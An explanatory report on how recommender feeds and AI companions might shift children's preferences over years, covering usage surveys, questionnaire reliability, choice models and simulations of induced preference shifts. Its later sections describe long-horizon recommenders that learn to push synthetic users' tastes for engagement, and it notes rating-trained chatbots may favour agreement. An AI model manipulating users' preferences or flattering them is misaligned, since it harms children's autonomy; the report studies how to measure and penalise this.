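# Measuring how AI systems shape children's preferences over years of use

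## How recommender systems and AI companions could change what children want

Recommender systems and AI companions both adapt to the person using them. A recommender system, such as YouTube's home page or TikTok's For You feed, selects and orders videos, songs, posts or other items by predicting how the user will respond. An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for an ongoing social or emotional relationship. Many children encounter such software before their teens, while they are working out what they like, what they think is true and what they want to become. It is still unclear whether the software changes any of this, or by how much, largely because such changes are hard to measure.

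### The recommendation loop

When a child opens a video app, the recommender estimates, for each item in a large pool, how likely she is to tap it, watch it to the end or come back for more. It combines these estimates into a score for each item and shows her the items with the best scores, called the slate. She chooses one, or autoplay starts one. The system records what she watched, for how long, and what she scrolled past, and uses these records to make its next predictions.

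Small differences can grow in such a loop. Suppose a nine-year-old likes drawing tutorials and gaming clips about equally, and the system estimates a 32% chance that she will finish a gaming clip and a 30% chance that she will finish a tutorial. If it ranks strictly by score, it recommends only gaming clips. She watches a few, the gaming score rises, and the system gathers no new evidence about tutorials because it showed none. After a month, her history looks like that of a gaming fan. Real recommenders usually mix in some items with less certain scores, so the drift is seldom this clear-cut. But the feed would narrow in much the same way whether the system had detected an existing preference or helped to create one, so researchers cannot tell which happened from the viewing record alone.

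Children have some understanding of how feeds respond to them, and they use it. In *Children’s Online Experiences* (2026), a report by the British communications regulator Ofcom, a 12-year-old girl explains that she clicks "not interested" on sad videos so that fewer of them appear on her For You page. About a third of 8- to 17-year-olds (35%) said they had used that button. But most of the time, children probably steer their feeds just by watching. Among those on social media, 65% said they mainly read, watch, follow or like, while 34% said they share, comment or post.

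### How an AI companion differs

A recommender picks from existing content, while a companion uses a language model to write each reply, based on the conversation so far, a description of the character it plays and, in many products, stored notes from earlier chats. If a child types in March that she gave up drawing because a classmate laughed at her, the chatbot can bring it up again in May. Unlike a video, it responds to what she tells it, and it can take part while she is still making up her mind. She can ask whether quitting was a good idea, object to the answer and get a reply.

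AI companions are hard to separate from ordinary chatbots. Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026) sorted the products by their marketing in *Talking to machines*, a survey for Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. Companies present assistants such as ChatGPT as tools for tasks and learning, and companions such as Character.AI as sources of friendship, emotional support or romance. But both kinds now offer memory and personalisation, and half of the children who had used an assistant had used it for something personal or social. Among companion users the figure was 45%, though only 77 children answered as companion users.

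Their uses of the two kinds of product differed more. Assistant users more often sought personal advice (46%, against 28% of companion users), while companion users more often chatted about their interests, role-played or flirted (43% against 28%). These uses overlap enough that a study of companions needs to include ChatGPT. Chatbots also overlap with recommender systems, since 48% of the children who had used either kind had asked it for suggestions or recommendations.

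Some of these exchanges are intimate. Among the same users, 12% had told the software a secret, and 10% said one reason they used it was to talk without being judged. The British online-safety charity Internet Matters (2025) found that 35% of children who had used a chatbot felt that chatting with one was like talking to a friend.

### What could change, and how

A preference is a lasting tendency to choose or value one thing over another, so a single click is at most weak evidence of one. Preferences in this broad sense include tastes, beliefs and aspirations, which can change separately. For example, a nine-year-old may like gaming clips more than drawing tutorials, believe that most people who stream games earn a good living from it, and aspire to stream games for a job. If she later learns how little most streamers earn, she could drop the aspiration but still like the clips just as much.

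The most familiar way to change someone's mind is a persuasive message, such as an advert telling the girl that a certain headset is the best, or a chatbot giving her three reasons to join the school's coding club. Such a message makes a claim and has a clear start and end, so researchers can test its effect in an afternoon by asking for opinions before and after.

Slow influence may not involve any message. Repeated exposure can make things more attractive merely because they are familiar, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. Narrower recommendations can influence the girl even if her preferences have not yet changed. Once the system stops recommending tutorials, she has fewer chances to choose them, and a skill she does not practise may become less fun. Habit can also keep her opening the app after school even when she no longer much enjoys the clips.

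Children imitate the people they watch, copying streamers' phrases, purchases and ideas of a good life. They also repeat what earns approval. A feed provides approval through likes and comments, and an AI companion can provide it in every reply. Developers train many chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can favour agreement, so a chatbot may encourage a child's plan to become a streamer more than a relative would.

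None of these routes necessarily harms children. The same loop could turn a passing interest in drawing into a lasting one, and 47% of the Australian users had asked an assistant or companion for help with new skills or hobbies. These effects are hard to study because each exposure may do almost nothing, so a test of one video or reply would miss an effect that builds up over hundreds of them.

### How many children use them

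Ofcom's *Children’s Passive Online Measurement* (2026) tracked 701 British children aged 8 to 14 for 28 days each, using software installed on phones, tablets and computers they used. The children spent the most time on YouTube, 49 minutes a day on average, and 1 hour 8 minutes among 8- and 9-year-olds. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025), a Pew Research Center survey of US teenagers aged 13 to 17, found that roughly three-quarters visit YouTube every day and 61% visit TikTok daily.

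Chatbots have spread quickly among the same age groups. The newest American figures come from the advocacy group Common Sense Media, which surveyed 1,211 children aged 9 to 17. In that survey, more than a third of 9-year-olds had used a chatbot (Youth AI Safety Institute, *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*, 2026), as had nearly three-quarters of 13-year-olds (Chatterjee, *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, 2026).

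| Source | Children and dates | What counted as use | Share by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, interviews | 3,426 in the UK aged 8–17, November 2025 to February 2026 | Having used AI for at least one activity | 56% overall; 66% at 16–17 |
| Ofcom, device tracking | 701 in the UK aged 8–14, October 2025 to March 2026 | Opening a standalone AI service for over one second in 28 days | 40% at 8–9; 54% at 10–12; 72% at 13–14 |
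| Herbert and colleagues | 1,950 in Australia aged 10–17, February to March 2026 | Having "ever used" any app on a list | Assistants: 64% at 10–12, 86% at 13–15, 89% at 16–17. Companions: 6%, 10%, 9% |
| Faverio and Sidoti | 1,458 in the US aged 13–17, September to October 2025 | Saying they "ever use" a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai" | 57% at 13–14; 68% at 15–17 |

The samples differ in quality. Pew drew its teenagers from a panel that recruits households mostly by randomly sampling addresses. The Australian survey used a volunteer online panel and matched it to the population on traits such as age, gender and region. This matching cannot correct for other ways in which families who volunteer for such panels may differ from those who don't.

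Wording matters at least as much, especially for social uses. Ofcom asked whether children had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend", and 11% of AI users aged 8 to 17 said yes. In the Australian survey, 17% of users had hung out or chatted with the software. Pew asked about "casual conversation", and *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16% of all teenagers had used a chatbot for it and 12% for emotional support or advice. Among chatbot users only, the group counted in the other two surveys, Pew's shares rise to 25% and 18%. Teenagers may admit to a casual conversation more readily than to having a chatbot for a friend, and Pew's respondents were older, so the gap between 11% and 25% is weak evidence of a difference between countries.

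The share of children who have "ever used" AI also doesn't show how much they use it. The British children who used ChatGPT spent an average of 1 hour 3 minutes on it over the 28 days, little more than YouTube's users spent on YouTube in a single day. A few children used chatbots far more. One 13-year-old girl opened PolyBuzz, an app for chatting with invented characters, 32 times on one Monday, for a total of 1 hour 38 minutes, and used it on 24 of the 28 days. PolyBuzz and Character.AI each reached about 2% of the panel. If companions do change what children want, they may have a sizeable effect on a small group that doesn't show up in a national average. The tracking could not measure use of chatbots built into other apps, such as Snapchat's My AI, so actual use is higher.

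### Why the effect is hard to measure

Even without recommender systems, most nine-year-olds would drop some of their hobbies and heroes by fourteen. Researchers therefore need to estimate a counterfactual baseline, which is how the same child would have developed without the system or with a different one. Exposure is also hard to measure because it is private and differs from child to child. Two classmates who both spend an hour on TikTok may see no video in common, and only 43% of the Australian parents whose child had used a companion knew about it. Researchers cannot tell from a log of minutes what a child watched or what a companion wrote. The outcomes that matter most, such as which subjects a teenager drops or which job she trains for, appear years after the exposure, when the company has already changed the software many times.

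Studies of this question use a few statistical ideas, the first of which is effect size. Researchers usually state it in standard deviations, which measure how widely individuals spread around their group's average. Suppose children rate their interest in a science career from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If those who used an app for a year average 4 points below comparable children who did not, the effect is 4 ÷ 20, or 0.2 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average app user would score at about the 42nd percentile of the other group. Researchers use this unit to compare studies that have different questionnaires.

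An effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small by convention, and a simple two-group experiment needs about 390 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it with the usual significance test. For an effect of 0.1, it needs about 1,570 in each group. Effects may also depend on how long children use a system. An app might shift a taste by 0.001 standard deviations a day, far too little for any short study to detect. If the shifts add up without fading, they reach a full standard deviation in 1,000 days, but if 1% of the accumulated shift fades each day, the total levels off at 0.1.

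Confounding occurs when a third factor affects both the exposure and the outcome, creating a link between them that the exposure did not cause. Among the Australian children, 17% of those with a diagnosed mental health condition had used a companion, against 7% of those without a disability or diagnosis. If companion users are less hopeful about the future, the condition may explain both their use and their outlook. Income could similarly confound a link between companion use and career aspirations. In the Pew survey, 14% of teenagers in households earning under $75,000 used Character.ai, twice the share in richer households. With recommenders, confounding is inherent because the system chooses what to show based on what the child already seems to like. A child who likes gaming will see a lot of gaming content even if the feed has never changed any child's tastes.

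Random assignment deals with this by letting chance decide who gets what. If researchers randomly assign half of 2,000 children to one version of a feed and half to another, the two groups will be closely alike, on average, in income, health, earlier tastes and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. A later difference larger than chance would normally produce must then come from the feed, provided that similar children stay in both groups to the end. Random assignment is easy to maintain for a week but harder over five years, because families move house and lose interest, and in a study of AI companions, a child assigned to go without one can download one in a minute.

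## Measuring tastes, beliefs and aspirations as a child grows

Random assignment is of little use unless researchers can measure what the children in each group like, believe and hope for, and make comparable measurements years later. They mostly rely on questionnaires, short surveys sent to a phone, reports from parents, choice tasks run outside the platform, and logs of the child's activity on it. These instruments fail in different ways and at different ages, so a change that appears in only one of them may come from the instrument.

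### Asking children and their parents

Researchers can use questionnaires to ask children directly about their tastes, beliefs and aspirations, but only once the children understand the questions. The survey methodologist Edith de Leeuw (2011), in *Improving Data Quality when Surveying Children and Adolescents*, puts the minimum age at about seven. She advises careful pretesting up to age ten, and thinks that children aged twelve and over can answer much the same questionnaires as adults if the wording is simple and concrete. Coombes, Bristowe and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing validity, reliability and participation in self-reported health outcome measurement for children*, reviewed 81 studies and found that children under five could not report reliably on their own health. Children up to seven needed questions with only two possible answers, and those over eight could use a three-point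 scale. The exact minimum age is disputed. *Parental presence is associated with parent–child agreement in quality of life assessment* notes that most quality-of-life questionnaires start at age eight, although American studies got meaningful answers from five-year-olds.

Wording can exclude children who are old enough in principle. De Leeuw recommends a readability formula:

reading age = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 10.59

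A 12-word question that averages 1.3 syllables a word has a reading age of about 9.4. A typical reader of that age would get only half of a comprehension test right, so she advises keeping a question's reading age about two years below the children's age. This question would therefore suit children from about eleven. Reading questions aloud doesn't fully solve the problem. In a Dutch dataset that she analysed with two colleagues, an instructor read attitude questions to 443 children aged seven and eight, and those with poorer reading comprehension still answered less consistently.

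Children aged seven to ten also tend to want to please the person asking. From about twelve, friends matter more, and a boy who fills in a questionnaire beside his classmates may hide that he likes drawing tutorials.

Researchers can measure beliefs by asking for an estimate and comparing it with the facts. Asking "Out of 100 people who stream games, how many earn a living from it?" helps separate what a teenager thinks is true from how much she likes streamers. Asking whether she agrees that "Streaming is a good job" mixes the two. Nine-year-olds may not understand proportions well enough to answer the first question.

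Questions about the past month also rely on memory, and de Leeuw warns that young children who cannot recall an event may describe their usual routine instead. Short phone surveys, a method known as experience sampling, ask one or two questions several times a day or week, such as what the child just watched and how much she enjoyed it. Children must be able to read and have a phone with them, so the method probably suits secondary-school pupils best. Children also ignore prompts when absorbed in something, so the surveys can miss the videos that held their attention.

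For children under seven, researchers often have to ask parents. De Leeuw considers parents good informants on facts such as visits to the doctor, but prefers to ask children about feelings. Tastes that form on a private feed are closer to feelings than to facts. Parents have some chance to observe emotional problems, yet *Emotional problems across development* (Riglin, Dennison and colleagues, 2024) found a correlation of only 0.58 between parents' ratings and 17-year-olds' own. The parents also needed to see more severe problems before they ticked "somewhat true". If a study switches from parents' answers to children's at eleven, it may record a jump even if the child hasn't changed.

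### Why clicks are not preferences

Logs of clicks and viewing time avoid most of these difficulties. They work at any age and record thousands of choices, although siblings who share an account have their choices mixed together. Economists call preferences inferred from choices "revealed" and preferences that people report "stated". But the choices in a log are limited to what the system offers. On YouTube Kids, which restricts search by default, recommendations are the main way to find a video, as Ungruh and Pera (2024) point out in *Ah, that’s the great puzzle*.

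A standard model of choice, the conditional logit, makes the problem precise. It describes each clip by a list of numbers, x, such as how much football or drawing it contains, and the child's preferences by a matching list, u. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives u·x, the clip's value to her. The probability that she picks clip x from slate s is

P(x | s, u) = exp(u·x) / Σ exp(u·x′)

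where the sum runs over every clip x′ in the slate. She is more likely to pick a clip that she values more, but never certain to.

Suppose a girl likes football and drawing equally, and her slate holds eight football clips and two drawing clips. All ten have the same value to her, so she picks each with probability 1/10 and chooses football 80% of the time, which makes her look like a football fan from her clicks alone. Under the model, a second girl who picks football half the time from the same slate prefers drawing, although her clicks make her look indifferent. She is four times as likely to pick any given drawing clip as any given football clip, so her u·x is higher for drawing by the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of the model that multiplies the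 exponential for each type of item by that type's share of the slate, which gives the same 80% for the first girl. To recover preferences this way, researchers need the whole slate, including the clips the child ignored, and a viewing history omits those.

The correction is only accurate if the model is. A child may decide between football and drawing before looking for a clip, and an indifferent child would then pick football half the time. The basic formula also ignores autoplay and the order of clips on the screen, and it measures the strength of preferences relative to how erratically the child chooses. If a girl chooses more consistently at fifteen than at nine, the model will show stronger preferences even if her tastes are the same. Carroll and colleagues add that a "preference" in their model describes behaviour at one moment and may miss what a person wants in the long term.

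In a choice task outside the platform, researchers decide which options children see. They can show every child equal numbers of football and drawing clips in random order, or give each child ten tokens to divide between a sketchbook and a football. Many four- and five-year-olds should be able to choose between two pictures, since in one pain study that Coombes and colleagues reviewed, many children of that age could tell apart two response categories but no more. These tasks are artificial, however. A child may choose differently when an adult is watching, or pick the sketchbook because she already has a football.

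Stated and revealed preferences often differ, even among adults. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) used a mock feed and a coin-allocation task to compare the two among Americans aged 18 to 24. Of the 38 people who passed the attention check and regularly got news from social media, only four showed no gap. The 20 whom the researchers went on to study said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with low-quality posts, which they blamed on the platforms' ranking. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the stated interests of 698 users of a news recommender with their clicks. For 77% of them, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests. But when the researchers shuffled the stated interests among users, the figure was still 62%, so a user's own stated interests predicted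 their clicks less well than the 77% suggests.

Evidence that a teenager's preferences have changed is stronger when what she says she likes and what she chooses from a controlled slate move in the same direction, because either measure can mislead on its own. She may claim to like documentaries because it sounds grown-up, and she may also watch prank videos she would rather avoid.

### When the same question changes meaning

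To compare a nine-year-old with herself at fifteen, a questionnaire must measure the same thing in the same way at both ages, a property called measurement invariance. Researchers usually test for it with a model of each answer:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

The trait is what researchers want to measure, such as interest in science, and they infer it from answers to several questions, called items. An item's loading is how strongly the answer reflects the trait. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* defines an item's intercept as the expected answer from someone with an average level of the trait. Each level of invariance adds a condition to the previous level.

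| Level | What must be the same at both ages | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which trait | The general structure of the trait, but no scores |
| Metric | The loadings too | Children's rank order, and links between the trait and other things |
| Scalar | The intercepts too (or, for items with a few fixed answers, the thresholds between them) | Average scores, and so growth or decline |

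When rating the item "I like science" from 1 to 5, a nine-year-old may think of slime and volcano videos, while a fifteen-year-old may think of chemistry tests. Suppose a girl's real interest stays one standard deviation above the nine-year-old average and the loading stays at 0.5, but the intercept falls from 3.5 to 2.5. Her expected answer drops from 4 to 3. A researcher who assumed scalar invariance would conclude that she had lost interest, and might blame her feed. Metric invariance fails when an item becomes a better or worse sign of the trait. For example, talking about science with friends may reveal little about a child's interest at nine and a lot at fifteen.

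Mental-health questionnaires show how easily scalar invariance can fail. Riglin and colleagues tested a five-item scale of emotional problems in two British cohorts, using parents' ratings of 15,820 children from ages 3 to 17 and 11,148 from ages 4 to 25. The loadings held steady across ages, but the thresholds changed. In the larger cohort, average scores could be compared between ages 3 and 5 and between ages 11 and 17, but not across the two periods. The researchers suggest following each child's rank among peers or scoring each child against norms for their age. In a study of recommenders, however, age norms recalculated from children who all use the system would hide any shift that it causes in all of them.

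Speyer, Auyeung and Murray (2022) report a more hopeful result from one of the same cohorts in *Longitudinal Invariance of the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire*. The questionnaire, which includes the emotional scale, showed scalar invariance from ages 7 to 16 but not at age 4. The statistical criteria may explain part of the disagreement, because only one of Riglin and colleagues' three fit measures crossed the threshold for rejecting scalar invariance in that cohort. Neither result applies to items about hobbies or jobs, so a study of tastes needs its own tests.

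According to the review *Self‐Report Questionnaires to Measure Big Five Personality Traits in Children and Adolescents*, some personality questionnaires offer younger children three answers and older ones five. This helps the younger children, but it makes scores from before and after the switch harder to compare. Using the same form throughout doesn't fully solve this, because the effect of question order can also vary with age. Fuchs found that it influenced the youngest respondents least.

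These problems affect randomised studies less. If two groups of fifteen-year-olds read "I like science" the same way, any misreading cancels out when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's. It doesn't cancel out if the feed changed how one group reads the item, for instance if they now associate science with explosions after a year of watching experiment videos.

### How steady the answers are, and what asking does

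Researchers also need to know how much a child's answers vary when nothing has changed. They ask the same questions twice, perhaps two weeks apart, and the correlation between the two sets of answers is the test-retest reliability. *Item Nonresponse in Face to Face Interviews with Children* describes research in which older children gave more stable answers.

Low reliability makes it hard to draw conclusions about one child. The 0-to-100 rating of interest in a science career has a standard deviation of 20 points. If its reliability is 0.6, the random error in a single answer has a standard deviation of 20 × √(1 − 0.6), or about 13 points, and the error in the difference between two answers has a standard deviation of about 18. A girl whose interest hasn't changed could easily seem to lose 18 points by chance. When the change is averaged over 1,000 children, the standard deviation of the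 error shrinks to about half a point, so researchers can still use the item to detect an effect on a group.

Unreliable answers also make tastes look less lasting than they are. If the true correlation between interest at nine and at fifteen is 0.7, and the item's reliability is 0.6 at nine and 0.8 at fifteen, researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.7 × √(0.6 × 0.8), or 0.48. Some of the apparent change in teenagers' tastes may therefore be error in their childhood answers.

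Surveying children repeatedly can change their answers, an effect that survey researchers call panel conditioning. If a girl answers a weekly phone survey about whether she wants to be a vet, she may start to think about it more, which could change what she wants, or she may repeat her last answer to finish sooner, which could hide a change. To estimate the effect, researchers can randomly assign some children to fewer surveys, or recruit new children of the same age at each round and compare their answers with those of children who have taken the survey before.

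### Aspirations and breadth of taste

The best-known measure of teenagers' aspirations comes from PISA, the OECD's international assessment of 15-year-olds. It asks students what job they expect to have at about 30. They answer in their own words, and coders match each answer to an international classification of occupations. Researchers can then count how many students expect to work in science, for example, or convert each job into a score for social status. An open question doesn't suggest answers to students, but it produces vague ones such as "business". The classification's categories may also be too broad to separate a streamer from other performers.

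The job a teenager says she expects also reflects both what she wants and what she thinks she can get. A girl who still dreams of being a vet may write "shop manager" after a bad year at school. A study of aspirations should therefore ask which job she would most like and which she expects. PISA surveys a new set of 15-year-olds in each round, so it can show that aspirations differ between cohorts but not that individual students changed their minds. Asking younger children the same question raises the problem of invariance again, since the answer "vet" may reflect a love of animals at nine and a choice of school subjects at fifteen.

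A feed could also narrow a child's tastes without changing her favourite genre. Researchers can measure breadth by entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is a genre's share of what she watches, and the sum runs over all genres. If she watches 50% gaming, 25% drawing and 25% music, H is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2, or 1.5 bits. If the shares become 90%, 5% and 5%, H falls to about 0.57 bits. Raising 2 to the power of H gives the number of equally watched genres that would be just as varied. That number drops from about 2.8 to 1.5.

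Entropy computed from a viewing log has the same weakness as clicks. The girl who likes football and drawing equally but sees four football clips for every drawing clip has a viewing entropy of 0.72 bits, although her evenly split tastes would give 1 bit. Entropy also stays the same if gaming and drawing swap shares. Researchers can detect a swap with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the average of two genre profiles minus the average of their entropies. It is 0 for identical profiles and about 0.15 bits for the change from 50/25/25 to 90/5/5.

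### Barrier-to-Exit

A system might also make existing tastes harder to leave behind. Rakova and Chowdhury proposed a measure of this in 2019, called Barrier-to-Exit, and demonstrated it on film ratings. Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, applied it to ratings of books on Amazon. For each reader, period and category, he multiplied each rating (r) by how well the book fits the category (m, from 0 to 1) and added up the results:

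c = Σ m × r

He then defined the reader's normal range as the average of her recent scores plus or minus two standard deviations. He counted her preference as changed when her score for a category went from above this range to below it, and defined the barrier as the sum of the scores in between. If a thriller fan's scores after her peak are 9, 7 and 4, and the next one falls below the range, her barrier is 20. If her score had fallen below the range straight after the 9, her barrier would be 9.

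The data covered about 51 million ratings from 1998 to 2018. After allowing for how many books people rated, Rystrøm found that the barrier grew by 1.8% a year, which compounds to about 43% over the 20 years. He doesn't regard this as a "smoking gun". Amazon's recommender probably relies mainly on browsing and purchases, which he could not see, and there were few observations from the early years. The study also has no comparison group, so a change in how people rate books could produce the same trend.

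The measure covers only a little over 50,000 of some 15 million users, because the rest lacked enough ratings or a change that met the definition. No barrier can be calculated for a reader who never left thrillers, so the measure leaves out the people whose tastes a system has fixed most firmly. It would be even harder to use with children, who may rarely rate anything and who drop interests as part of growing up.

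### Recommenders trained mostly on adults

How much children's recorded tastes differ from adults' depends on the medium. *Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children Across Domains* (Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues, 2025) compared children's genre profiles with those of "mainstream" users, the age group that supplied most of each dataset. Children were users under 18 for films and books, and under 17 for music. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two groups was 0.071 for books, 0.013 for films and 0.006 for music. Teenagers' listening moved closer to the mainstream as they got older. The gap for books is partly due to a genre made up of children's books.

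The researchers then trained several recommendation algorithms and tested how well each predicted choices left out of its training data. The table gives results for iALS, a widely used personalised algorithm. The accuracy score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the algorithm ranks items the user chose nearer the top of a list of 50.

| Dataset | Mainstream users | Children | Children, after training on children's data only |
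|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.197 |
| Books | 0.080 | 0.106 | 0.034 |
| Music | 0.030 | 0.038 | 0.033 |

Children got worse film recommendations than mainstream users but better music recommendations. The difference for books could be due to chance. Popularity probably explains the contrast between films and music. Children played fewer different songs, played them more often and leaned towards hits, which algorithms tend to recommend. In films and books, they chose less popular items than mainstream users did. The book genres that the algorithm recommended also matched children's past reading less well than adults'.

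Training on children alone made this algorithm less accurate in all three datasets. Adults' data may help it predict children's choices, or it may just have had too little data to learn from, since the film data included only 218 children among 5,949 users. An earlier experiment suggests that too little data was the reason, at least for music. In *The Impact of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children*, Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera trained the same algorithm on 1,215 children from another music dataset. It was as accurate for these children as when it was trained on all 18,065 users, and its recommendations matched their usual genres better.

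These scores measure only how well an algorithm predicted what children went on to watch, read or play. But a mismatch in genres also matters for measuring change. If a recommender offers a thirteen-year-old more adult genres than she would pick from the full catalogue, her log will shift towards those genres straight away, before her preferences have changed. Growing up would also shift her log towards adult genres.

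## Separating a system's influence from growing up

If a thirteen-year-old's tastes really have changed, the feed may have changed them, or she may simply have grown up. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to compare her with the same girl at the same age after two years without that feed, but they can never observe that version of her.

### With the system, minus without it

Suppose two weights that add up to 1 describe how much a girl likes drawing and football. At 11, she gives drawing 0.6 and football 0.4. At 13, after two years with a feed, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. If they would have been 0.4 and 0.6 without it, the induced preference shift is

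(0.2, 0.8) − (0.4, 0.6) = (−0.2, +0.2)

The feed then accounts for half of the change since she was 11, and everything else in her life for the other half. Researchers can measure the first pair of weights but have to estimate the second, the counterfactual baseline. Their estimate depends on what they take "without the feed" to mean.

| Baseline | Question it answers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
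| No system | What does having the feed change? | Something else fills the time |
| A random feed | What does the system's selection change, if she watches anyway? | It reflects whatever is common in the catalogue |
| A chronological feed | What does ranking change, compared with showing the newest posts from accounts she follows? | The algorithm may have led her to those accounts |
| Her earlier self | How much has she changed? | It counts growing up as influence |

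Researchers who compare children's preferences with and without a system need to specify what would replace it. A girl without YouTube might spend the hour at football practice and come to like football more, which would change the baseline. She would also hear about videos from classmates who still use YouTube. Taking it away from her alone therefore measures a different effect from taking it away from her whole class, and the difference could be large for tastes that spread among friends.

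A child given a random feed keeps watching clips, but the system no longer selects them for her. If 70% of the clips in the catalogue are about gaming, though, most of the clips she sees will be about gaming too.

An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, shows why a chronological feed's value as a baseline depends on which feed people used before. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them finished the study. Switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed moved an index of their political views towards conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching it off for people who had been using it had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led some users to follow conservative activists,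 and they kept following those accounts after it was switched off. Only 24% of participants had been on the chronological feed beforehand, and they may differ from the rest in other ways, which could explain part of the difference in results. Even so, if a teenager's tastes don't change when researchers switch off her algorithm, it may still have influenced them years earlier.

A child's earlier self is the easiest baseline because it needs only two measurements and no estimate. But it can miss influence as well as exaggerate it. If the feed had kept the girl at 0.6 and 0.4 when she would otherwise have moved on to football, comparing her with her earlier self would show no influence.

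Formal definitions of influence differ in how much choice of baseline they allow. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, define influence as any difference from how a person's preferences would have evolved if the system had done nothing. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, let the baseline vary with culture and stage of development, so the right comparison for an educational chatbot may be a human tutor. They also propose limits on how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences away from the baseline. Their measure compares average preferences, which can hide effects within a group. If a feed pushed half a class towards football and the other half equally far towards drawing, the average would not change.

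### Estimating tastes under a different feed

In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to estimate the baseline from records a platform could already hold. They assume that a user has hidden preferences, u_t, at each step t. These are part of a larger internal state, which also includes, for example, what she expects the feed to offer next. The recommender shows her a slate of items, she picks one, and her internal state changes in a way that depends on the slate. The recommender has data only on the slates and her picks.

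The researchers train a neural network on these records to estimate, from a user's history, how likely she is to have each possible set of preferences at the next step. A choice model uses this estimate to predict what she will pick from the next slate, and training adjusts the network until the predictions fit her real picks. The records don't include users' preferences, so the network learns whatever preferences would explain their behaviour if the choice model is right.

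The researchers use the network as a simulated user to see what a new feed would do. They draw a set of preferences from the network's estimate, let the new feed produce a slate of items, simulate the user's pick, add the slate and the pick to the history, and repeat. Running the simulation many times gives a range of possible futures.

This procedure starts from users as they are today, after earlier feeds have influenced them. For the thirteen-year-old, it would predict how her preferences would change over the next two years under a different feed, but the question is about the last two. Carroll and colleagues therefore describe a variant that first estimates a user's initial preferences from her later behavior, then simulates forward under another feed. However, it cannot estimate her preferences from before her first recorded choice, and a child may have watched for years on a parent's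 account by then.

The next step is to compare the simulated preferences with a set of "safe shifts", changes that the designers trust not to be a problem. One candidate is no change from the initial preferences. Another is "natural preference shifts", ideally the changes that would occur in someone who could see and consider everything in the catalogue. No such person exists, so the researchers use a random feed as an approximation. A large departure from the safe shifts is a reason to investigate a feed, but it doesn't prove that the feed does harm.

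They measure the departure by

D = Σ E[x·u_actual − x·u_safe]

where x is the item that the user picks under the feed, E is the average over possible outcomes, and the sum runs over all steps. D is how much more she values what she watches, given the tastes she has developed, than she would have valued it with the safe ones.

A football clip in the example is x = (0, 1), so its value to the girl is her weight on football. That weight is 0.8 at 13 and would have been 0.6 without the feed, so D is 0.2 for this clip. If the baseline is her earlier self instead, D is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and 0.2 of ordinary development is counted as influence. Any error in estimating her weight without the feed causes an equal error in D. If that weight would really have been 0.7, the true D is 0.1.

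D can be negative, unlike an ordinary distance. For a drawing clip, it is 0.2 − 0.4, or −0.2. If 80% of her picks are football clips, D averages 0.12 per pick, but if she picks football and drawing equally often, the average is zero, although her tastes have shifted just as far. D therefore depends on what she watches as well as on how she has changed. One option that Kanwal and Tran suggest is to add up the absolute differences between the weights, which gives 0.4 whatever she watches.

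### Results with synthetic users

Carroll and colleagues tested all this on synthetic users, because nobody can observe a real person's true preferences to check an estimate. They represented preferences as directions on a circle and programmed users to drift towards tastes the users expected the feed to satisfy. They also made users choose more consistently near two points on the circle. This made those users more rewarding to serve, so that a recommender would benefit from shifting users' preferences towards those points. They then generated 10,000 histories of ten steps each.

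Carroll and colleagues compared a short-sighted feed, which maximised engagement at the next step, with a long-horizon feed, which used reinforcement learning (a form of trial and error) to maximise total engagement over all steps. They also trained a long-horizon feed with a penalty for departing from the safe shifts. Subtracting the scores they report gives D for each feed.

| Feed | Engagement | D against a random feed | D against initial preferences |
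|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | 8.58 | 7.57 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 0.71 | −0.93 |

The long-horizon feed got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its D against a random feed was more than twice as large. Adding the penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and D by over 90%. The penalized feed's negative score in the last column means users would have valued what they watched slightly more with their initial tastes than with their final ones.

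These figures come from the synthetic users' true preferences. A real platform would have to rely on the trained network's estimates, which were less accurate. For the long-horizon feed without a penalty, the estimated D against a random feed was 3.53 instead of 8.58. The network still ranked that feed as worse than the one with a penalty, so the method may be better at comparing feeds than at measuring how much a feed changes people.

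None of this is evidence that an existing platform has changed a child's tastes. Carroll and colleagues expect real people's preferences to change in more complicated ways, partly through their beliefs about the world. They think modeling these changes may require much more data and more varied data. A platform that had always used similar feeds would have few records of how people respond to anything else.

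### Why changing users can pay

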